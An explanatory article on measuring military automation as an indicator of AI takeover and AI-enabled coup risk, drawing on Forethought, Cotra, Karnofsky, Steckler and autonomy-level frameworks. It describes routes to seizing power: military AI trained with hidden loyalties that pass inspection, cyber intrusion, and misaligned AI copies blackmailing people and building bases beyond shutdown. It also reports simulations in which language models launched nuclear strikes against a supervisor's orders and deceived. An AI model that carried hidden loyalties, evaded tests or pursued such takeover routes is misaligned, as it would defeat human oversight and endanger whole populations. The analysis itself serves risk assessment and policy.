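# Indicators of military automation and the risk of AI takeover

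## What is tracked and why it bears on AI takeover

Military automation means machines doing work that people used to do in or for armed forces, from firing weapons to repairing engines. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) points out that weapons that select and attack targets with no human input at the time have existed for decades. The early ones were simple and tightly constrained, but AI makes longer and more open-ended deployments possible. Some analysts argue that armed forces run largely by machines would make it easier for an AI system, or for a few people commanding AI, to seize power. Indicators of military automation are measurements that should show how far a country has moved toward such forces while there is still time to react.

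AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over human societies against the will of the people in them. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group of people seizes a state using AI that obeys them. Both depend on hard power, the ability to compel others by physical force, and in most countries the army has more of it than anyone else.

Takeover scenarios usually also assume a misaligned AI, meaning one that tends to act against what its developers, its users or society intend. Misalignment can be trivial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The worry about takeover is that a far more capable system could make the same kind of error, conceal it and resist correction.

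According to that report, three conditions must hold together for people to lose control of AI in a way that is extremely hard or impossible to reverse. The AI must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use that capability, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Military automation bears on opportunity, because an armed machine with authority to fire is part of a critical system, has access to the physical world and has permission to do harm there. Counting such machines doesn't show whether AI has the capability or the tendency, and experts disagree widely about both. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first.

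A practical reason to count vehicles, budgets and repair crews is that they are much easier to observe than the dispositions of a neural network. Arms inspectors have long relied on physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a Cold War missile treaty under which inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 from the outwardly identical SS-25 by its neutron signature. No comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will do harm.

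### Why seizing power has taken so many people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, starts from the point that even dictators depend on others. Dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern and workers to run the economy, and all of these people can refuse. In mature democracies, soldiers seldom even attempt a coup, because they are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

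A coup's success depends largely on that expectation. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on an AI safety podcast, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. Soldiers dread fighting their own countrymen, so in a crisis they want to be on the side that is going to win. A plotter therefore has to make the army believe that the coup has already succeeded, which is why coup-makers try to seize the radio station. They may also assemble the senior commanders and announce that everyone present has agreed, expecting that nobody will object. A minority can win this way, so Forethought thinks a few battalions may be enough. But the plotter is still gambling on what thousands of people will do, and he can lose power later even if the coup succeeds. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave power back after discontent had spread through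 society, to which the soldiers themselves belonged.

Once machines replace soldiers, whoever is plotting a takeover no longer has to persuade troops to take part. Whoever writes and installs the machines' software decides in advance whom they obey. Strikes and civil disobedience also become less effective if machines can do the strikers' work.

Engineers could build machines that refuse unlawful orders more reliably than a frightened conscript would, and Forethought recommends that they do. But commanders may not want weapons that judge their orders. So far, military AI has simply followed instructions, and human operators have been responsible for legality. If militaries remove those operators without replacing their judgement, they also remove a check on power, even if nobody intends to.

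Forethought, which published the argument in April 2025, assumes AI much stronger than any that existed then. These systems would surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, and could control robots able to replace soldiers completely. Forethought also assumes that armies, despite their caution, will adopt such systems for fear of falling behind rivals.

### Four routes from automation to seizure

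The most straightforward route, which requires no secrecy, is a command structure that puts one person's orders above everything else. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask that military AI obey him. Specifying when a machine should refuse is hard, and a crisis leaves little time to do it. Forethought describes a scenario in which developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, so the robots obey some illegal orders. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army that simply did what the president said would violate the clear intention of the US Constitution, but he could not be confident that the text forbids one.

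A military AI has a hidden loyalty if its developer trained it to behave normally in every test but serve somebody outside the chain of command when that person gives the order. If the AI models that design the next generation already have the loyalty, they can pass it on and help their successors pass the tests, so inspection at the time of purchase may come too late. A supplier far ahead of its competitors might also be the only one with the expertise to check its own product. Davidson also gives reasons why planting hidden loyalties may be too difficult. Armies will use hundreds of different systems that interact in complicated ways, and it could be impossible to keep secret control of them all from one point. The plotter would also risk somebody examining stored copies of the model years later with a better test.

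Intrusion means breaking into systems that an army has already fielded, to disable some and take control of others. Armies are vulnerable to cyberattack now, but a 2025 Forethought paper concluded that military systems were neither autonomous enough nor common enough for a break-in to let someone seize a country. That could change if a small group had far better cyber capabilities than everyone else. The risk would be greater if one company's AI had designed most of an army's machines in a hurry, because many of them might share the same weaknesses.

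A secret build-up creates a new force outside the regular one. Today that takes many people working for a long time, and someone reveals it. AI that could handle both the research and the factory work would eliminate the need for most of those people. A head of state might abuse procurement rules to equip a personal guard, or a company with broad industrial dominance might convert its plants to weapons production. This route requires the most capable technology, and Davidson concedes that it depends heavily on what superintelligent AI could achieve with a fairly small amount of physical infrastructure.

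A takeover through command rules, hidden loyalties or intrusion requires that the state has already deployed military AI, since otherwise the plotter has no machines to order, subvert or break into. A secret build-up requires no prior deployment, so figures on fielded weapons could stay low while somebody assembled a force elsewhere. Evidence on how many workers a weapons factory needs partly makes up for this, because a build-up can stay secret only if few people are involved.

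### When the plotter is a machine

A misaligned AI could exploit the same openings. A president might insist on an army that obeys only him and wrongly believe that the AI running it is aligned. His coup may well succeed, but he would hold office only until the AI acted on its own. By removing every other check on the AI, he would have, as Davidson puts it, laid the groundwork for AI takeover. The danger lies in mistaken confidence, since a president who knew the AI was misaligned would be foolish to give it control of the army.

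The match is closer still for hidden loyalties. An AI that conceals whom it serves looks the same to an inspector as one that conceals a goal nobody planted. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview for AXRP, took some comfort from this, because a company able to train a secret loyalty into its AI ought to fear that the AI already has a secret goal of its own. Davidson replied that the company might trust its private tests, which the AI had never learned to pass. He granted that a company seriously worried about misalignment would hesitate to push its AI into the armed forces for a coup. He also expects planted loyalties to become feasible before spontaneous ones, because a large research effort can coach a model through tests that a scheming model would have to work out for itself. If he is right, the danger from human plotters will come sooner, though the systems to watch are the same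 for both.

The intruder may be an AI with strong cyber skills that isn't acting for any human. The number of machines open to intrusion is the same whether the intruder is an AI or a person.

Xu and colleagues (2025), whose work Fujimoto and Benz summarise, tested 12 language models in simulations and found catastrophic actions and deception that no one had asked for, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's commands. These results come from simulations, and escalating against orders does not show that a model would try to take power. But they give some reason to doubt that a military AI will obey its commander.

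### In, on and out of the loop

How much opportunity a machine has depends largely on whether people can approve or stop its actions. For example, an email program might write replies for you. If it sends each reply only after you approve it, you are in the loop. If it sends each reply after thirty seconds unless you press cancel, you are on the loop, which means you can watch and intervene. If it sends replies immediately, you are out of the loop, because no person can intervene in time. You would also be out of the loop if you had only half a second to press cancel, because you couldn't react fast enough to use the button.

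Military systems span a similar range. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, covers systems from those that offer options for people to accept or reject to those that act without real-time authorisation or oversight. It also cites research on automation suggesting that people who only monitor a machine lose track of the situation and find it harder to step in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people checking an AI's annotations were less likely to correct its mistakes when correction took extra effort. Annotation is very different from military targeting, but the finding suggests that a formal sign-off should not be taken as proof that a person made the decision.

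Whether a weapon has a crew aboard is separate from whether a person decides when it fires. A drone has no one aboard, but its pilot may steer it by radio and approve every shot. A crewed ship can carry a defensive gun that fires by itself.

### Indicators, thresholds and tripwires

An indicator is a sign that observers watch for because it would bear on a danger, and an indication is documented evidence that the sign has appeared. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* takes this distinction from a warning method used by intelligence agencies. If the indicator were the share of strikes that no person approves, a documented rise in that share would be an indication. The institute's seven indicators concern the behaviour of AI models, such as deception and resistance to shutdown. It grades the evidence from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, where control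 mechanisms have failed and corrections no longer work. Measures of military automation complement these indicators by showing what a misbehaving model could gain control of.

A leading indicator changes before the thing it warns of. Orders for uncrewed aircraft, for example, rise before the squadrons exist, which gives a parliament time to ask questions. A threshold is a value at which the meaning of a measurement changes, such as the point at which a force could go on fighting without its people. A tripwire ties a value, fixed in advance, to an action. For example, a legislature might resolve that if more than a fifth (an invented figure) of a force's armed units can fire without approval, purchases stop until outside inspectors have reported. Settling the response early matters because those who want more automation will have an incentive to reinterpret the number once it is reached.

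Choosing thresholds is the weak point of this kind of tracking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to determine at what thresholds AI models would be likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory measures, and adds that capabilities may interact in ways that obscure when a threshold has been crossed. Indicators of military automation have a similar problem, because a modest level of autonomy in each weapon could matter a great deal if a single account can command all of them. A tracker therefore needs several indicators that cover different parts of the system.

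| Indicator | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Autonomy of single weapons | What can one fielded weapon do without a person, function by function? |
| Share of functions with a person deciding | In how much of the force's work does a person still make the decision? |
| Uncrewed share | What part of the force, by money, units or firepower, has nobody aboard? |
| Labour in production | How much weapons output would a country lose if every factory worker left? |
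| Labour in maintenance | How long would the equipment keep working with no people to service and repair it? |
| Network reach | How many armed units could take orders through one system, account or supplier? |
| Rule changes | Are doctrine, law and organisation giving machines more authority to act without approval? |

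## How much automation would be enough

These measurements can be used as warnings only once someone decides how much automation is dangerous. Analysts' answers range from a few automated battalions to an economy that could keep running without any humans. Others see no particular threshold, or think any threshold is very far off.

### A few battalions

The lowest threshold comes from the history of coups. Forethought argues that even a partly automated army could pose a serious coup risk, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when other units stayed out.

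Three battalions of 700 soldiers would total 2,100 people. The US armed forces have over two million troops, according to Steckler (2026) in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, so the plotters would command about 0.1% of them. Using larger units would change this little. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, a battlegroup, which combines infantry with tanks, artillery and engineers, has about 600 to 1,200 troops. Three battlegroups of 1,200 would still be less than 0.2% of US troops.

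By the same arithmetic, a force of two million contains about 950 groups of that size. None of them has ever seized the US government, so something other than numbers must hold coups back. Plotters usually lack troops who will obey them. A War on the Rocks article about Singh's research describes a junta that called off its attack on a parliament at the last moment because its members were almost certain that their troops would not obey. The coup collapsed soon afterwards. A junta with obedient machines would not have had that reason to call off the attack.

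The outcome also depends on the other 99.9% of the force. Davidson told Filan that a plotter with a third of the army loses if the other two thirds back the incumbent and know this about each other, but can win with a tenth if the rest are unsure of one another. Applying the same reasoning to machines, Davidson said it would be enough for 10% of an army's AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotter, provided that the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. An AI that stays out of political disputes would help whoever moves first in a coup, though a developer might well regard it as the safe option. A tracker therefore has to assess how the machines outside the plotter's control would behave.

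It is hard to predict whether human soldiers would stand aside for machines, because there are no cases to learn from. Soldiers dread fighting their own countrymen but may not dread shooting at a drone, so robots might meet more resistance than a battalion of conscripts would. But the robots wouldn't lose their nerve when the shooting started.

The historical cases also come from particular kinds of country. Singh's *Seizing Power* analyses 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Drawing on his work, the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports that coups were most common in Africa, followed by Latin America, and that an army that has carried out one successful coup is much more likely to attempt another. An announcement that soldiers have overthrown the government is easy to believe in a country where it has happened before, but would not be in Washington.

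Established democracies are more exposed to what Davidson calls an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one after another. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but had become authoritarian by 2020. A president who does this is already the lawful commander, so other units have less reason to intervene. Even a small automated force could matter at the end of the process, when he needs to enforce an order that human soldiers would refuse.

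So 0.1% is a defensible threshold for the size of an automated force that answers to one person, if there is good reason to think everyone else would not intervene. It makes little sense as a threshold for automation across the whole army, since 2,000 autonomous machines split among several hundred officers would not enable any one of them to seize a capital.

### Lasting without people

Holding a capital for a week is much easier than holding a country for years. Armies use up fuel, ammunition and spare parts, and the people who supply them can stop. In a second group of arguments, the threshold is therefore the point where machines no longer need people to keep them running.

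At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defined a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI. AI systems would reach it once they had enough chips, power plants and robots to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair their data centres and keep the electricity on. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. Cotra cares about this milestone because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too.

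Cotra's definition requires deployment as well as ability. An AI that could run a power station by operating robots doesn't count if people still do the maintenance and nobody has built the robots. She doesn't expect deployment to lag behind ability for long, because she thinks companies will automate the whole supply chain for AI as soon as they can. She thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

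In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance that AI will no longer need humans within 20 years at less than 10%. His median guess is 50 years. Most of his reasons concern physical work. A robot is of little use if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week and it has to go back to the factory. Chip plants in Taiwan depend on thousands of technicians who know things about particular machines that no textbook records. Lee thinks that if they all disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this kind of knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error.

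In the part of the debate most useful for a tracker, Cotra and Lee discuss a weaker milestone, which is how many people an AI population would still need. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand could be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks the number is more like tens of millions, because mines, forests and telephone poles are far apart and someone has to be at each one to do the 1% of the work that robots can't. Even tens of millions is a small part of humanity. Lee accepts that an AI could direct such workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, if the workers were willing, though he hopes they would refuse.

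Being needed gives people power only if they can collectively refuse to work, and governments have often used force to rule workers they depended on. Cotra concedes that AIs might take over the world and stay in control while still relying on humans for important physical tasks. AI self-sufficiency is therefore a late threshold. It would end people's leverage as workers, but they may have lost most of that leverage long before.

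In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones of automation for any sector of the economy. A sector reaches adequacy when its machines can produce at least some output without people. It reaches parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human who teams up with a chess computer can only defer to it or make the team play worse.

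According to Cotra, removing the humans from any major sector so far would eliminate all of its output. If all farmers vanished, their combine harvesters would sit idle and everyone else would starve. She expects AI research to reach adequacy first and would not be shocked if it already had. Supremacy in AI production, which covers everything from power plants to chip factories, would come much later. She thinks that machines able to do all of that without people would also be better without people at any physical contest, including war. By then every country would rely on a fully automated military and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to, so a tracker that flagged only this stage would give its warning far too late.

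### The human-removal test

Cotra's milestones can be turned into a measurement for a single military function, such as patrolling a border or supplying a front line:

**D = 1 − (output without people ÷ output with people)**

Both outputs cover the same stated period, which begins when the people leave. D is 1 if nothing gets done without them and 0 if their absence makes no difference. A function reaches adequacy when D first drops below 1, and supremacy when D drops below 0. Parity requires a second calculation, which removes the machines and keeps the people. A function has reached parity when that loss is larger than D. The two losses don't have to add up to 1, because people and machines depend on each other. Cotra guesses that farming would lose well over 90% of its output without machinery, yet it would lose all of it without farmers.

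D depends heavily on the period. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a force watches a border with drones and normally keeps ten in the air at all times, or 240 flight hours a day. An automatic hangar refuels and relaunches them, so nothing changes on the first day without people. But nobody repairs the drones or refills the fuel tanks, so each day they fly eight hours less than the day before, and after 30 days they stop.

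| Period | Flight hours with people | Flight hours without people | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| One month (30 days) | 7,200 | 3,720 | 0.48 |
| One year | 87,600 | 3,720 | 0.96 |

The same drones can operate fully independently for a day but would be almost useless over a year without technicians. A plotter who needs them only for a weekend could rely on them, but a regime that wanted to rule without technicians could not.

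The last row also shows a weakness in the formula. A D of 0.96 is below 1, so the function would count as adequate, although no drone has flown for eleven months. The hours flown came from fuel and spare life that people provided beforehand. A tracker should therefore also report the loss on the final day of the period. In the example, this loss is 97% after a month (8 hours instead of 240) and 100% after a year.

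Current drones would do much worse. Steckler points out that people still load larger attack drones onto catapults and switch on the small ones by hand. If the border drones needed a launch crew, only those already in the air would contribute. With an average of six hours' fuel left, those ten would fly a total of 60 hours, so D would be 0.75 for the first day and 0.99 for the month.

The test's result depends on which people it removes. Sending home the airfield crew but keeping the refinery workers would make the force look more automated than it is, so the strict version removes everyone and leaves only the stocks they had built up. An army could run the one-day test as an exercise, but analysts would have to estimate the results for a month or a year from breakdown rates and stores of fuel and parts.

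In a real coup, some technicians would stay and work for the plotter out of conviction or fear, so D overstates the plotter's difficulties. It is more accurate for an AI acting without human helpers. D also doesn't measure who gives the orders, so drones with a D of 0 could still be under sound civilian control.

### No sharp line

Khursheed and Turner argue in *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* (2026) that each integration of AI into armed forces lowers the capability an AI would need to take over, and they doubt that there is a threshold level of automation. An AI capable enough to invent new weapons and build them in secret could take over without any military deployment, while a much weaker one would need an army that was already largely automated. Many combinations of capability and deployment between these extremes would also be enough.

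In 2022, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky described the case with the least deployment, arguing that AIs could defeat all of humanity even if they were no cleverer than people. In his scenario, a developer trains an AI around 2036 that can do any job a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year. There would be over 100 times as many copies as active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. They could earn money, rent servers, and recruit or blackmail human allies. Eventually they could have their own factories and weapons, on property where nobody could shut them down.

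Karnofsky expects AIs to be operating robots and weapons by then because that will be profitable, but he doesn't think his argument depends on it. If AIs were already flying military drones, they could defend such a base fairly easily. His conclusion does depend on his assumption that the AIs all want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it. Several hundred million AIs working remotely would also need people and factories to become an army, though military automation would make that process considerably shorter.

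Automation might also affect whether a misaligned AI attempts a takeover at all. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI has to weigh the possible gain against the chance of failure. Suppose that it values control at 100, carrying on as before at 20, and failure at 0. An attempt then makes sense only if it has a better than 20% chance of success. If new command software raised its chances from 10% to 15%, it still wouldn't try, but a second upgrade of the same kind, taking them to 25%, would make an attempt worthwhile. The numbers are invented, but they show how gradual integration could lead to a sudden change in behaviour. Karnofsky makes a similar point about warning signs when he compares AI takeover to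 civil wars, in which people go from not fighting to fighting quite quickly once they see a chance to win together.

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that risk is higher when fewer nodes control a decisive share of the force, where a node is any person or system that receives orders and passes them on or carries them out. His example is the US Air Force's plan for a crewed aircraft that directs a handful of autonomous drones. The pilots whom the drones replace could have questioned an order, hesitated or refused. If another machine later coordinates the drones, the last person in the chain of command is one level further up, and an attacker needs to compromise fewer nodes. Two armies with the same number of autonomous weapons could therefore have very different levels of risk. How large a share is decisive depends on what everyone else would do.

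Counting only military machines may also miss civilian robots that an AI could use. RAND, a US policy research organisation, warns that a single software update could make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. It thinks that combining highly capable AI with mobile, dexterous robots that have powerful onboard computers could create a systemic vulnerability. Many of those robots would be in warehouses and homes, so no defence ministry would list them.

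The risk does seem to rise gradually with automation, but this doesn't give the builder of a tracking system a number to use as a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and can't present that decision as a finding from the data.

### The armed forces as an obstacle

Steckler, a former US Army company commander, thinks all of this underestimates how hard it is to take over an army. His unit alone had about $400 million in attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid. The equipment was guarded, needed people to operate it and was not connected to the internet. The same is generally true of the thousands of aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces that the United States keeps at home and at roughly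 750 bases abroad.

Steckler argues that an AI could seize hard power only by taking control of the existing arsenal, building its own, or persuading armies not to fight. The first would be possible only if the United States replaced much of its present equipment with technology that is still theoretical. Even the drones that the military now describes as AI-enabled mostly have human pilots.

Steckler doubts that such a replacement would happen quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made mounted cavalry obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler blames such delays on competing cultural, financial and political interests within so large an organisation, which also affect budgets and purchases. He adds that the world would become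 more alert to the risk in the meantime, and that several unlikely things would have to happen together.

Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that even an army eager to change may struggle to automate. Commercial AI does well in favourable institutional conditions that may not exist in war, where complexity and uncertainty have tended to defeat ambitious automation. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the need for speed will eventually push people out of the loop, but he expects this to take decades.

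Steckler's figures are good evidence against a takeover by hacking, and against AI soon defeating the whole US military in battle. They are weaker evidence against a coup, because an armoured brigade in Germany can't affect events in Washington during the first few days. A president who abuses his position as commander also doesn't need to hack offline tanks, because their crews follow orders. If an AI persuaded leaders to order their troops to stand down, which is one of Steckler's three routes, the size of the force would hardly matter.

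Slow institutions also offer more protection if a takeover would require a lot of automation than if it would require only a little. The army can buy drones without giving up its tanks, just as it could buy tanks before retiring its last horse. It could remain 95% conventional for decades and still have an autonomous force large enough for a coup within a few years. The average pace of change is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a few thousand machines under one command.

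### What the disagreement depends on

These analysts disagree in large part because they want to prevent different things. An analyst worried about a coup has to ask whether machines could act without people for a few days, while one worried about permanent control has to ask whether they could do so for years.

| Outcome to prevent | Period for the human-removal test | What else matters most |
|---|---|---|
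| A coup in one country | Days or weeks | Whether other units and the public would resist |
| Lasting rule against the will of the population | Years | Whether workers could refuse to repair and supply the force |
| AI control that needs no people at all | Indefinite | Whether machines run the mines, chip plants and power stations |

Even if a few battalions could take a capital, they couldn't take the world, because other countries have their own armies. Forethought argues that very rapid AI development could make one country dominant over all the others. In 2025 it thought that country would be the United States or possibly China. A coup there could then give the coup's leaders control far beyond the country's borders. If no country gains such a lead, anyone who wants to rule the world faces Steckler's obstacles again in every major military power.

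Foreign armies might not help much if AI ran them too. In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra expects every country's military to come to depend wholly on AI for protection against everyone else's AI. If the systems running the American and Chinese forces were both badly misaligned, she thinks they might cooperate to remove both governments, even if they wanted different things afterwards. Her example comes from AI 2027, a fictional scenario. Karnofsky makes a similar argument against relying on a balance of power between many AIs: if the AIs are willing to work together against humans, only their combined numbers and resources matter. Both arguments depend on that willingness, and rival systems with different goals would also have reasons to betray each other.

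The deepest disagreement is about how capable AI will be. Steckler starts from today's equipment and the usual pace of military procurement. Cotra and Forethought consider what would happen once AI does most research, including weapons research. Cotra thinks AI could do the work of millions of AI researchers, where there are now thousands. If she is right, the history of the cavalry and the floppy disk is of little use for prediction, because the new weapons would be so much better than the old ones that armies would have to adopt them quickly. If AI's abilities in the physical world improve as slowly as Lee expects, Steckler's timetable is the better guide. Anyone tracking military automation has to take a view of AI capability from elsewhere and state which view they are using.

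### Setting the tripwire below the threshold

Even if the threshold for a takeover were known, an alarm would need to be set below it, because the point of no return may come first. This is the time after which people trying to prevent a takeover can no longer do much to reduce the risk, and it may come years before any AI or dictator is visibly in charge. For example, AI systems that were still too weak to seize power might become so profitable throughout the economy that no government could restrict them. An army could get into the same position by retiring the units it would need to operate without its machines.

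A tripwire therefore has to be set below the threshold. How far below depends on how fast the indicator is rising and how long a response takes. Suppose the threshold is reached when 20% of a force's firepower works without people, the share is rising by three percentage points a year, and a legislature needs three years to get the data, agree on a response and change what the army buys. The tripwire should then be set at 11%. If the share doubles every two years instead, it should be set at about 7%. These figures are invented too, but the calculation works with real ones.

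A threshold of 0.1% allows almost no automation before it is crossed, so the first automated unit of that size would already exist by the time anyone had measured it and debated what to do. The sensible precaution is to decide who may command such units before the army buys them. Forethought suggests dividing control of autonomous weapons among many officers, so that a general could direct a large number of them only through human subordinates, or requiring several people to approve any order to a large group of these weapons.

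## Rating the autonomy of one fielded weapon

Any estimate of how much of an army could fight without people has to start with what each weapon does when its crew stop controlling it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field still lacks an accepted standard or benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous. Analysts usually borrow one of three scales, each of which measures something different.

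### Who decides, how hard the job is and who picks the target

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) set out ten levels of automation for remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and engineers have since applied the levels to many other machines. The levels are best known in the wording of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). At level 1 a person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 up, the computer acts without giving the person a chance to veto. It reports every action at level 7, only on request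 at level 8, and only when its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

This scale measures who makes a decision. Level 5 puts a person in the loop, level 6 puts them on the loop if they have enough time to intervene, and level 7 puts them out of it. The steps from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7 matter a great deal for takeover risk, but the step from 7 to 8 hardly matters, because at both levels the weapon fires before a person can intervene.

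The US standards agency, NIST, sponsored a broader framework called ALFUS, which came out of 17 workshops with officials, military users and contractors. In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) rate an unmanned system on the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment and its independence from people. They explain that independence alone isn't enough, since a washing machine needs nobody during a wash cycle but isn't an advanced robot. The environment rating is useful for tracking takeover risk because a weapon that works only over open sea is little help in seizing a capital.

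The independence rating is harder to use. A reference table in the framework bases it partly on how much of the time a person interacts with the machine, from 66–95% around level 1 down to 6–35% around level 7. A drone pilot who takes two seconds to approve each of three strikes during a ten-hour flight interacts with the drone for less than 0.02% of the time, which would put it close to level 10. But the same table places a machine whose decisions a human approves around level 4, which describes the drone better because the pilot decides every strike.

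The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines three categories of weapon system, which depend almost entirely on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous system can do the same, but is designed to let an operator step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, though it may search for and track targets, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact.

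An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as one formation of enemy tanks. A general class of targets or a particular model of tank doesn't qualify. In an example from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person chose.

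The directive's definitions also overlap, because it defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do and a semi-autonomous one by what its owners *intend* it to do. A drone that could choose its own targets, but whose crew always choose for it, fits both. According to Just Security, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones only because of doctrine and policy.

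### Why one number is not enough

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2012 that the department stop using levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, objected that levels imply that people hand a whole task to a computer, that a vehicle operates at one level throughout, and that each level is technically harder to reach than the one below. In practice, a drone may fly itself to an area, wait while a person studies the pictures, and then steer itself again during the attack. The board also thought that levels focused designers on the machine rather than on how it and its operators work together.

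In 2017, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a dataset of 381 military systems, compiled from open information. They recorded separately what each system could do by itself in moving, targeting, gathering intelligence, working with other systems and monitoring its own condition, rather than giving it a single level of autonomy. Separate records distinguish an unarmed transport robot that drives itself from a stationary missile battery that picks its own targets. Parasuraman and his co-authors had proposed a similar approach in 2000, with separate ratings for automation in gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

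Averaging several autonomy ratings for one weapon does not produce a meaningful score, because autonomy levels are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not the distance between steps. Huang and colleagues average ratings in an example of a scoring tool, although their framework includes the caveat that the gaps between consecutive levels may differ. In the example, a task scores 6 on one measure with a weight of 1 and 8 on another with a weight of 1.2, for a composite of (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8. A true weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and come to 7.1.

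If a weapon's levels are averaged, its ranking can depend on how the levels are numbered. For example, weapon A might be at level 10 for steering, which it does itself, and level 2 for choosing targets, where the computer lists options and a person decides. Weapon B might be at level 5 for steering and level 6 for choosing targets. A averages 6 and B averages 5.5, so A appears more autonomous. Another analyst, who thinks the middle steps are larger, could relabel level 5 as 7 and level 6 as 9, leaving 2 and 10 unchanged. The levels would still be in the same order, but B would now average 8 while A still averaged 6. B is also more worrying, because it attacks unless someone vetoes the attack in time.

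A tracker can safely call one weapon more autonomous than another if it rates at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. Otherwise the ratings don't rank the two weapons, and the tracker should keep the whole row. Huang and colleagues raise the same problem about their three axes. They ask whether designers could trade scores of 5, 5 and 5 for 2, 5 and 8, which also add up to 15, and leave open whether the total is useful. The working group generally thought that a single index oversimplifies.

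### What it can do, how it is set up and how crews use it

Even a careful rater can misjudge one function by confusing a weapon's abilities, its settings and its actual use. These differ for the Altius, an attack drone made by the American company Anduril. Just Security reports that the Altius can recognise and track targets by itself and coordinate attacks with other drones, and that Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator still has to make the final decision to attack each target. The Altius is therefore close to out of the loop in its abilities, on the loop in Anduril's marketing and in the loop in how crews reportedly use it.

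The dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, is about how it has been used. Its manufacturer, STM, says that a human operator fully controls its strikes. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, with no data connection between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously there, which STM disputes. STM's manual is not enough to establish how the drone was used in Libya, and other buyers may use it differently.

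The way a weapon is used may also vary within a single deployment. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack. Such a drone may switch between waiting for human authorisation and acting by itself, as the mission requires. The paper argues that labels such as "human-in-the-loop" fail to capture this switching, and that oversight should start from the weapon's behaviour.

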